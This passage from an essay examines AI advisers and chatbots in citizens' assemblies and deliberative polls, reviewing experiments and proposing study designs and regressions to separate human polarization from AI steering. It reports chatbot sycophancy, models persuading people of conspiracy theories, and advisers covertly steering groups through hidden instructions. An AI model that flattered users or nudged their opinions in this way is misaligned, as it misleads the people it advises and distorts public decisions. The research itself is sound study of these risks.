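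The original system did not check facts, and its assembly heard no experts. If every member shares a mistake, the group statement may repeat it, and members may then endorse it more confidently because everyone else has.

### Arguments that nobody has raised

Another kind of AI tool adds arguments to the discussion. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) asked groups of four or five people to discuss for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. They had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. In some groups, a bot compared the conversation with this list after two, five and eight minutes. Each time, it picked a missing argument at random and asked whether the group had considered it.

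In the first of two experiments, with 1,786 people, participants in groups with the bot mentioned 16.2 different arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, with 2,611 people, the averages were between 16.2 and 17.4 with the bot and 15.4 without it. The bot worked most reliably when it appeared as a moderator. When it appeared as an ordinary participant, it had a detectable effect in the first experiment but not in the second. Telling people it was an AI made no significant difference.

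The count included arguments that participants mentioned in reply to the bot. The bot raised three arguments per discussion, so a gain of one or two may just reflect those replies rather than more arguments that participants thought of themselves. Even so, an argument that members discuss is more likely to influence them than one that never comes up.

The bot did not make members contribute more equally. In the second experiment, people whose group had the bot felt they had less opportunity to take part and, in most versions, thought the discussion was less representative. The main results concern what people said and how they felt about it, not whether they reached better conclusions.

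A prepared list can help with arguments that experts know and members have missed, but not much with facts that only one member knows. On the panel about bus services, a bot could at most raise accessibility as a topic, which might prompt the wheelchair user to mention the ramps.

### A Finnish experiment without published results

A randomized experiment in Finland should provide a more direct comparison. In April 2026, researchers at the University of Turku brought together 470 students in 86 online groups to recommend rules for the use of AI in university studies. Each group had a trained facilitator and about two hours. According to *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, the experiment separately varied whether groups used AI to learn about the topic and whether they used it to combine members' views. The results should show which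 use matters and whether both together have a larger effect than either alone.

The final report (Kulha, Leino and colleagues 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies*) lists the students' recommendations but leaves the effects of the language model for later publication. Students asked for clear guidelines, training and openness about AI use, and said that AI should not replace their own thinking. Participants rated the discussions highly, but the report does not compare ratings from groups with and without AI.

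Because the topic is AI, students who have just found an AI tool helpful or annoying may carry that experience into their recommendations. Any difference between the groups in the eventual results could then reflect what students thought of the tool rather than how it changed their deliberation.

*Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a chatbot that researchers in Wuppertal also tried in a German citizens' assembly. The chatbot answered participants' questions from material supplied by the assembly's experts. The evaluation used surveys, interviews and observation in that one assembly, so it can show how people used the chatbot but not what they would have concluded without it.

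### Does flattery harden opinions?

AI can also introduce its own errors. One is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with the people who use them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. If every member of a like-minded group consults such a chatbot before deliberating, they may arrive more certain of their shared view.

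Some experiments support this concern. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on chatbot conversations about four political topics, and warn in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that flattering chatbots could create echo chambers. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. An ordinary chatbot that wasn't told to flatter them made them more confident but less likely to find the rule.

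The broadest test suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as dividing money, forecasting the stock market and judging public policies. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked with a chatbot before making their final choice, and others chose without one.

The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study flattered people, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it supported the person's initial lean. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without the chatbot. This effect was significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, and people moved significantly further apart in only one. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the study had predicted that the chatbot would move people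 further apart.

When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, its advice became more one-sided and no longer brought people significantly closer together. But even this version did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that useful information in the advice usually outweighed the flattery.

They also report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, but sometimes found one when models were explicitly told to flatter or challenge people. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. An ordinary chatbot seems unlikely to make most people more extreme on most questions, although it may do so on particular tasks, and the risk is greater if someone sets it up to flatter.

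All these people consulted the chatbot alone. Someone whose view has become more moderate in private may still become more extreme when talking to like-minded people. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the chatbot raised people's confidence. That could make group members less willing to follow a mistaken first speaker or to listen to someone who knows better.

### Advisers that favour one side

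Conlon and Schwardmann measured whether people who leaned different ways moved closer together, not whether they moved toward an opinion the chatbot favoured. Both can happen at once. If an adviser recommends 0.5 to someone at 0.2 and someone at 0.8, and each moves a third of the way, they end at 0.3 and 0.7, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.4. If the adviser had recommended 0.9 to both, the gap would have shrunk by the same amount, but they would have ended at about 0.43 and 0.83, and their average would have risen from 0.5 to 0.63.

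The chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer, so people were at least partly responding to good information. Tasks that depended on personal preferences had no correct answer to check against, so convergence there could have come from the chatbot raising considerations that people had overlooked or from it nudging everyone the same way.

AI can persuade people of false claims as well as true ones. Li and colleagues cite two studies by Thomas Costello and colleagues. In the 2024 study, conversations with AI lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In the 2026 study, language models persuaded people to believe such theories. A large shift toward an adviser's view is therefore no evidence that the view was right.

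A few lines of hidden instructions can also change an adviser's influence. Conlon and Schwardmann compared two chatbots that had been given different instructions on how to behave, and the difference changed people's decisions. Members of an assisted body would not normally see such instructions. Whoever writes them has much the same power as someone who writes a briefing, but participants and outside observers can read a briefing.

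### One model advising every group

Averaging cancels out many separate errors, but not an error that everyone takes from the same adviser. Suppose people estimate the cost of a project, and their errors are random, with a typical size of £20 million. The adviser's estimate is £10 million too high, and everyone who consults the adviser moves their own estimate 30% of the way toward that figure.

| Typical error | One person | Group of 25 | Average of 100 such groups |
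|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | £20.0m | £4.0m | £0.4m |
| Same adviser for everyone | £14.3m | £4.1m | £3.0m |

The adviser makes each person considerably more accurate, has almost no effect on the accuracy of a single group, and makes the average of all the groups about seven times less accurate. If each group had its own adviser, and those advisers made independent errors of the same typical size, the average of all the groups would be off by only about £0.4 million. An adviser could therefore do well in an experiment that tests people one at a time but harm a large assisted body. In practice, people also share biases that averaging does not remove, so a good adviser may still do more good than harm.

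Members may also forget that they share a source. If five members privately ask the same chatbot, each may come to the meeting with what sounds like an independent opinion, and the group could then count one source five times, as the committee did with the test report.

Using several AI models may help less than hoped. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent can write an opinion from what it remembers about its user, or interview the user about the topic first. The study measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical in content.

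| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on the site's own system | 0.745 | 766 |
| From memory, on users' own systems | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with the same phrase. Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar. Agents with more information about their users did not write more distinctive opinions either. Low and colleagues suggest that the agents may be expressing the model's default view of a topic instead of what they know about their users.

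The comparison is limited because only 33 opinions were based on interviews, and people who sat through an interview may differ from those who did not. The site also lets agents see the other opinions in a deliberation, so some may have copied one another. Similar wording does not show that the opinions were wrong, and these agents spoke for people instead of advising them.

Still, the finding suggests how groups of language models could fail as groups of people do. If an agent states a default view and leaves out what only its user knows, the group loses that fact before deliberation begins. If agents copy the first opinions they see, an early mistake could spread as in a cascade. Low and colleagues did not test either possibility with a hidden profile or by changing the order of opinions, and they did not measure whether agents became more extreme.

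A language model also cannot simply stand in for a group of citizens. *Künstliche Intelligenz wirkt vernünftig. Aber denkt sie wie wir?* (Veri, 2026) describes a comparison of 60 language models with 190 people who had deliberated on subjects such as climate change and migration. Veri warns that an answer can sound plausible without resting on good arguments.

### Which faults has AI reduced?

None of these experiments shows that AI reduces polarization in groups of people. Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice usually draws individuals away from their initial leanings, which is promising, but groups using the Habermas Machine moved toward their majority's position. The most useful test would be to give AI advisers to some like-minded groups and not to others, and compare their polarization indices. Li and colleagues had 88 one-sided groups but compared only the quality of their discussions.

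The evidence is somewhat better on neglected information. Vuk and colleagues showed that a bot can widen the range of arguments a group discusses, and Conlon and Schwardmann found a small gain in accuracy for individuals, but neither study gave different facts to different members. A chatbot would address the problem directly by interviewing each member privately and then reminding the group of facts that only one person had mentioned, but none of these experiments tested this approach with a hidden profile.

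No experiment covered here measured whether AI makes a group less dependent on its first speakers. The Habermas Machine removes speaking order, because members write their opinions before they see anyone else's. The chatbot that Li and colleagues used also gets people to work out a view before they hear from the group. Both should make cascades less likely, but so would having members write their first judgments on paper. To show that AI adds anything, researchers would have to compare an AI-assisted body with an unassisted one that takes the same precaution.

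## How much of a gap can be put down to the unassisted side?

Suppose an assisted and an unassisted body both begin with average support of 0.60 for a proposal. The unassisted body ends at 0.65 and the assisted body at 0.56. From the 0.09 gap alone, we can't tell whether discussion raised support in the unassisted body, the adviser lowered it in the assisted body, or both.

Researchers can learn more about the cause of a gap if each body consists of many small groups with different starting views. Polarization raises support for the proposal in groups that lean toward it and lowers support in groups that lean against it, while an adviser favouring one side may move all the groups the same way. A simple regression can separate these patterns, though it is offered here as an illustration and is not an established test.

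### Splitting the gap

For each body, researchers compare every group's change with its starting average and fit a straight line:

change = common shift + amplification × (starting average − 0.5)

The common shift is how far a group would move if it started at the midpoint. Amplification is positive if groups move further in the direction they already lean, and negative if they move back toward the middle.

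Suppose the unassisted body has an amplification of 0.5 and no common shift, and the assisted body has a common shift of −0.04 and no amplification. With three groups in each body, the results would be:

| Starting average | Unassisted group ends at | Assisted group ends at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Average: 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |

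Amplification raises the unassisted average by 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.5), or 0.05. The other 0.04 comes from the common shift in the assisted body. Unassisted polarization therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the gap, but whether it was an error depends on what the members learned.

The calculation requires groups with different starting points, because if every group had started at 0.60, a rise of 0.05 would fit a common shift of 0.05 and an amplification of 0.5 equally well.

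Reporting the parts in points is also safer than reporting them in percentages, which can exceed 100%. If the adviser had moved the assisted groups up by 0.02, the gap would be only 0.03, and unassisted polarization would account for 167% of it.

Researchers already use a similar regression for individuals. As Esterling and colleagues explain, Cynthia Farrar's team predicted each person's final answer from their first answer, the other members' average first answer, and where the group met. If the first two have weights of 0.7 and 0.2, the group's amplification is their sum minus 1, or −0.1, so members can influence one another without the group polarizing.

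### When polarization cancels out

Suppose instead that half the groups start at 0.40 and half at 0.60. The unassisted groups end at 0.35 and 0.65, so their overall average stays at 0.50. The assisted groups end at 0.36 and 0.56, an average of 0.46. Every unassisted group has polarized, but polarization contributes nothing to the gap of 0.04 between the averages.

The polarization index has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a common shift. Researchers should therefore report both the overall average and the index.

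Polarization cancels out only if it is equally strong on both sides. If groups at 0.60 rise to 0.65 while groups at 0.40 stay where they are, the overall average rises by 0.025. The regression would then give an amplification of 0.25 and a common shift of 0.025, although only the groups at 0.60 moved. Two starting points are too few to tell which description is right, because a straight line fits any two points. If groups started at many points, a plot could show the one-sided pattern, with changes that stay near zero below the midpoint and grow larger above it.

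### How large could the human share be?

Observers often know only the two bodies' final conclusions. They can still roughly estimate how much of the gap came from the unassisted side by looking at how far similar unassisted groups moved in earlier studies.

In the 21 Deliberative Polls that Luskin and colleagues studied, the polarization index averaged about −0.02 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.04 to 0). The average for online polls alone was almost the same. In the Colorado experiment by Sunstein and colleagues, the index averaged about +0.05 across the three topics for Boulder and +0.14 for Colorado Springs. The index for the Finnish groups that discussed Swedish freely falls between those for the polls and Boulder.

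The table applies these figures to two bodies that both start at 0.60 and end 0.09 apart, with the unassisted body higher.

| The unassisted body behaves like | Its movement | Movement of the assisted body |
|---|---|---|
| An average Deliberative Poll | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| Free discussion of Swedish in Finland | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| Boulder | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| Colorado Springs | +0.14 | +0.05 |

How much of the gap polarization explains depends on how the unassisted body was run. It probably explains none of the gap if that body was a well-run Deliberative Poll. If the body resembled the Colorado Springs groups, polarization could explain the whole gap, and the assisted body would have polarized too.

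The direction of the gap matters as well. If the unassisted body had ended at 0.56 and the assisted one at 0.65, polarization on the unassisted side could not have caused the gap, because the unassisted body would have moved toward the middle.

These averages are rough guides, and a single body can exceed them. On global warming alone, the index for Colorado Springs was about +0.24. Chance can also produce a gap. If group changes have a standard deviation of 0.10, two unassisted groups that start at the same position will finish at least 0.09 apart about half the time. With ten separate groups in each body, the averages will differ by that much only about 4% of the time.

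### Noise in the first answers

Regression to the mean can look like moderation here, as it can in the polarization index. If r is the share of the variation in starting averages that reflects real differences between groups, the regression will on average give

measured amplification = r × true amplification − (1 − r)

If r is 0.8, a true amplification of 0.5 appears as 0.2, and a true amplification of zero appears as −0.2. The comparison between the two bodies is less distorted, because the same bias affects both. In the example, the difference in amplification would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and its contribution to the gap would fall from 0.05 to 0.04.

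Researchers can avoid most of this problem by asking the starting questions twice, on different days, then using the first set of answers to place each group on the scale and the second to calculate its change. The measured amplification is then r times the true amplification, and researchers can estimate r from the agreement between the two sets. Esterling and colleagues use a more elaborate model that separates real changes on a left–right scale from noise, but it needs answers on at least three topics before and after discussion.

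### When human error looks like steering

Even without noise, the regression shows how groups moved but not why. A common shift doesn't prove that the adviser steered them, because groups can all move the same way with no AI present. In the Finnish immigration experiment, both camps became more permissive relative to the control group, and in the experiment by Schkade and colleagues, mock juries raised their dollar awards.

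In another example, after Tanzania discovered large reserves of natural gas, researchers invited a nationally representative sample of voters to discuss how to use the revenue. According to Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, deliberation increased support for independent oversight of the money, limits on government borrowing, and selling gas abroad instead of subsidizing fuel. It also reinforced the public's existing preference for spending the money quickly. If an AI adviser had been present, observers might have credited or blamed it for all these shifts.

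Missing information can create a gap that looks even more like steering. Suppose many panels are each deciding whether to renew a bus company's contract. Every panel has one member who uses a wheelchair and knows that drivers often fail to lower the ramps, but none of them mentions it. In the assisted body, the adviser brings up the ramps, and average support for renewal falls by 0.04 in every panel.

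As in the first example, the regression would show a common shift of −0.04 in the assisted body and none in the unassisted body. But the adviser has only supplied an accurate and relevant fact, so this is not steering. The unassisted panels' mistake accounts for this part of the gap, even though those panels did not move.

A flattering adviser could make the members of each group more confident of the side they already favour. This would appear in the regression as amplification, so observers might mistake it for ordinary group polarization. The evidence that flattery has this effect is mixed, but the regression could not rule it out. If flattery in one body and discussion in the other each produced an amplification of 0.5, there would be no gap between the two bodies.

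Steering can look like a cure for polarization. Suppose an adviser favours an answer of 0.4, and every group moves a fifth of the way from its starting average toward that answer. The regression will show a common shift of −0.02 and an amplification of −0.2. A body that starts at 0.60 will end at 0.56, as before. If we compare amplification in the two bodies, we will attribute 0.07 of the gap to the difference in how they treat their initial lean, but only 0.05 comes from the unassisted side, and the other 0.02 is part of the adviser's pull.

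A sound argument for 0.4 could produce the same pattern. Researchers can use the regression to decide what to investigate, but they have to change what groups hear to find out why the groups moved.

### A study that could tell them apart

A better study would recruit people willing to take part with or without AI and randomly assign them to one of six arms. Esterling and colleagues warn that without random assignment, their model would probably pick up differences in who chose to sit together.

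All six arms would receive the same briefing. The final averages in the table are invented and assume that every arm starts at 0.60.

| Arm | What members receive after the briefing | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | No discussion | 0.60 |
| Plain discussion | Free discussion without rules | 0.65 |
| Careful discussion | Discussion with a moderator, rules and private first judgments | 0.61 |
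| Written facts | Careful discussion, plus the adviser's facts on paper | 0.58 |
| AI adviser | Careful discussion, plus the adviser | 0.56 |
| Second adviser | Careful discussion, plus an independent adviser | 0.58 |

In this example, free discussion moved people up by 0.05, while reading the briefing had no effect. The gap between free discussion and the AI adviser is 0.09. Adding the safeguards removes 0.04 of that gap, and adding the written facts removes another 0.03. The remaining 0.02 covers everything else about the adviser, including good explanations and steering. Groups with the second adviser ended at the same point as groups with the written facts, which suggests that the last 0.02 is specific to the first adviser.

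Without the written-facts arm, researchers could attribute the whole 0.05 gap between careful discussion and the AI adviser to steering. The careful-discussion arm helps keep researchers from blaming unassisted groups in general for faults that a moderator could have prevented.

*How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* (Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues, 2017) is a precedent for the briefing-only arm. It reports that information alone had no significant effect, while deliberation changed opinions. The New Haven experiment found much the same on revenue sharing. A new study would still need this arm in case its briefing did change people's minds, because researchers could otherwise credit that change to the discussion or the adviser.

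The written-facts arm is harder to set up, because an adviser may tell each group something different. Researchers could pair each group in this arm with a group that has already used the adviser. They would list the facts the adviser gave, remove recommendations and persuasive wording, check the facts, and give them to the group in the written-facts arm.

This would not remove all steering. An adviser can mislead people with accurate facts if it mentions only those that support one side, and the written list would have the same slant. Reviewers with opposing views could identify the missing facts, and some groups could receive a list that includes them. If those groups reached a different conclusion from the others, the adviser's selection of facts probably mattered.

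Members should vote privately before the briefing, after it, after any private conversation with the adviser, and after the discussion. A flattering adviser would probably make people more extreme before they talked to one another, while ordinary polarization would appear only after the discussion. Li and colleagues took the last three of these measurements in their experiment.

Organizers should also randomize the speaking order in each group so they can check whether conclusions depend on who spoke first. An adviser that speaks during the discussion could speak first in half its groups and, in the other half, only after every member has spoken. If the two halves hear the same facts but reach different conclusions, the adviser's position in the order has influenced them.

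Transcripts can show whether groups overlooked what only one member knew. Researchers could give each member a relevant fact that nobody else in the group has, then record whether it comes up, who mentions it and whether anyone responds. Someone should remove references to the adviser before the transcripts are coded, so that the coders don't know which arm each one comes from. If careful groups without AI rarely mention the planted facts, neglected information may explain some of the gap between them and the written-facts groups.

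### How many groups?

The number of groups matters more than the number of people, because members of the same group influence one another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two arms at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

groups per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If group changes have a standard deviation of 0.10, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 63 groups per arm. The five arms that hold discussions would then need 315 groups, or 3,150 people in groups of ten. Such a study would be large but not unrealistic. Li and colleagues had 128 to 132 groups in each condition, though with only three people per group.

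The assumed standard deviation is reasonable but slightly low. In the 21 Deliberative Polls, groups moved by an average of 0.092 in one direction or the other. If those changes followed a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation would be about 0.115, and each arm would need 84 groups. But some of that variation came from differences between topics, so groups discussing the same question should vary less.

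Detecting smaller differences takes many more groups. In the invented example, researchers would need 392 groups in each of the two arms to confirm the 0.02 difference that remained after the written facts. With only 63, they might find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that the adviser did not steer anyone.

Measuring amplification can also take more groups than measuring averages. If individual views have a standard deviation of 0.3, the starting averages of randomly formed groups of ten will have one of about 0.095. Detecting a difference of 0.25 in amplification then takes about 280 groups per arm. If organizers form some groups that lean strongly each way, so that the standard deviation of the starting averages is 0.2, 63 groups per arm are enough, but these groups would be more one-sided than those in a typical mini-public. Both estimates ignore noise in the first answers,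 which would raise the number of groups needed.

### Moving the baseline

Researchers who believe that human error caused a gap may be tempted to keep improving the unassisted body until the gap disappears, perhaps by adding a moderator, then a panel of experts, then a new briefing. When the body agrees with the AI, they conclude that its earlier versions were wrong.

This reasoning is circular, because it uses the AI adviser's conclusion to judge whether the human deliberation was good. If the adviser is wrong, the researchers will reject sound designs and stop at the first one that produces the same mistake. For instance, the new briefing might close the gap only because its writers copied the adviser's slant.

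Researchers who keep redesigning the unassisted process may match the assisted body's conclusion by luck. Suppose the redesigns make no real difference, and the true average for unassisted groups is 0.09 away from that conclusion, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between groups. If each version is tested on five new groups, their average has about a 5% chance of landing within 0.02 of the conclusion. Over ten versions, the chance that at least one does is about 41%.

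The remedy is for researchers to publish the design before anyone knows what the AI adviser will recommend. It should specify the arms, briefing, questions, number of groups and main comparisons, along with the adviser's version and instructions. Researchers should then run all the arms over the same period and report the results of every arm, including any in which the groups' conclusions differ from the adviser's.

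*Deliberative Democracy and Resource Rents in Tanzania* (Birdsall, 2015), a trial registration, lists the information and deliberation treatments and the planned tests for peer effects, leader effects and polarization. Sandefur and colleagues later reported no evidence that peers or facilitators had distorted the results. Because the researchers had registered these tests, readers can be more confident that they did not add them later to support a favourable conclusion.

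If researchers find a serious fault in the unassisted body, such as a false statement in its briefing, they should correct it. They should judge the correction by the facts, not by whether it narrows the gap with the AI-assisted body. They can test safeguards on separate problems with known answers, such as hidden-profile tasks, and then apply the successful ones to a new question.

### Judging AI by human deliberation

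In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) treat human deliberation as the standard for judging AI's influence. They argue that people who disagree about a policy can still agree that Deliberative Polls are a fair way to form opinions. If talking with an AI changes opinions in similar ways, that is some evidence its influence is legitimate.

Hewitt and colleagues asked 4,088 Americans to rate policy proposals from 0 to 10, talk with one of six language models, and rate the proposals again. They assigned three quarters of the participants to discuss the policy topic and the rest to discuss travel. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average. The researchers compared the average change on each of 65 proposals with the change in one of four American Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023.

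Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after people discussed them with an AI, both on questions about American politics and on questions about how chatbots should behave. The link was not detectable among people who had talked about travel, so simply using a chatbot does not explain the result.

In the regression's terms, the AI conversations and the polls produced similar common shifts but may have differed in amplification. The standard deviation of people's views rose by about 0.1 points after the AI conversations, whereas it fell by 0.13 in the polls. Democrats and Republicans moved 0.31 points closer together in the polls but did not move detectably closer after talking with an AI.

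Hewitt and colleagues suggest flattery as a possible reason, though their analysis does not confirm it. The rise in spread did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). Another possible reason is that people in the polls met members of the other party, while those in the experiment talked only with a chatbot.

The match in average changes is reassuring because a model that pushed people in arbitrary directions would be unlikely to produce it. The polls also ended before the experiment began, so nobody could redesign them to agree with the AI. Hewitt and colleagues had registered their main questions in advance.

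But a match across many proposals does not rule out steering on a few of them. An AI could match the polls on 64 proposals and push people hard on the last one without changing the overall correlation much. It could also move people twice as far as they moved in the polls on every proposal, and the correlation would stay the same.

Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one by one, especially where an AI's influence would benefit the company that made it. This matters for their own questions, since more than half concern chatbots. The supplement to *DeliberationBench* lists questions in which AI companies have an obvious interest, such as whether chatbots may use people's past conversations without telling them and whether chatbots should avoid romantic relationships with users.

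Agreement could also come from a shared mistake. If a poll's briefing and a model's training data leave out the same fact, both may move people in the same wrong direction. The models may also have learned from the briefings or from reports about the polls. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the choice of briefing material can never be completely neutral.

When the AI and a poll disagree, the comparison cannot show which was right. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that an AI might sometimes inform people better than a Deliberative Poll does, and they advise against training models to match the polls. Such training would make later agreement between the two uninformative, just as redesigning the baseline to agree with the AI would.

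The study also cannot show how much of a particular gap is due to people and how much to AI. Its participants were online volunteers who each talked alone with a chatbot. The polls had brought together different people, up to six years earlier, for group discussion and sessions with experts. Some of the facts may have changed in between, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. Randomly assigning people to poll-style groups with or without an AI adviser would remove most of these differences.

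The six models in that study came from different companies, yet their effects on opinion did not differ significantly on any of the 12 topics after correction for multiple tests. A second commercial model used as an adviser may therefore give similar advice to the first because both share the same bias. A panel of human experts, or a model that works only from sources chosen by a rival team, would provide a more independent check.
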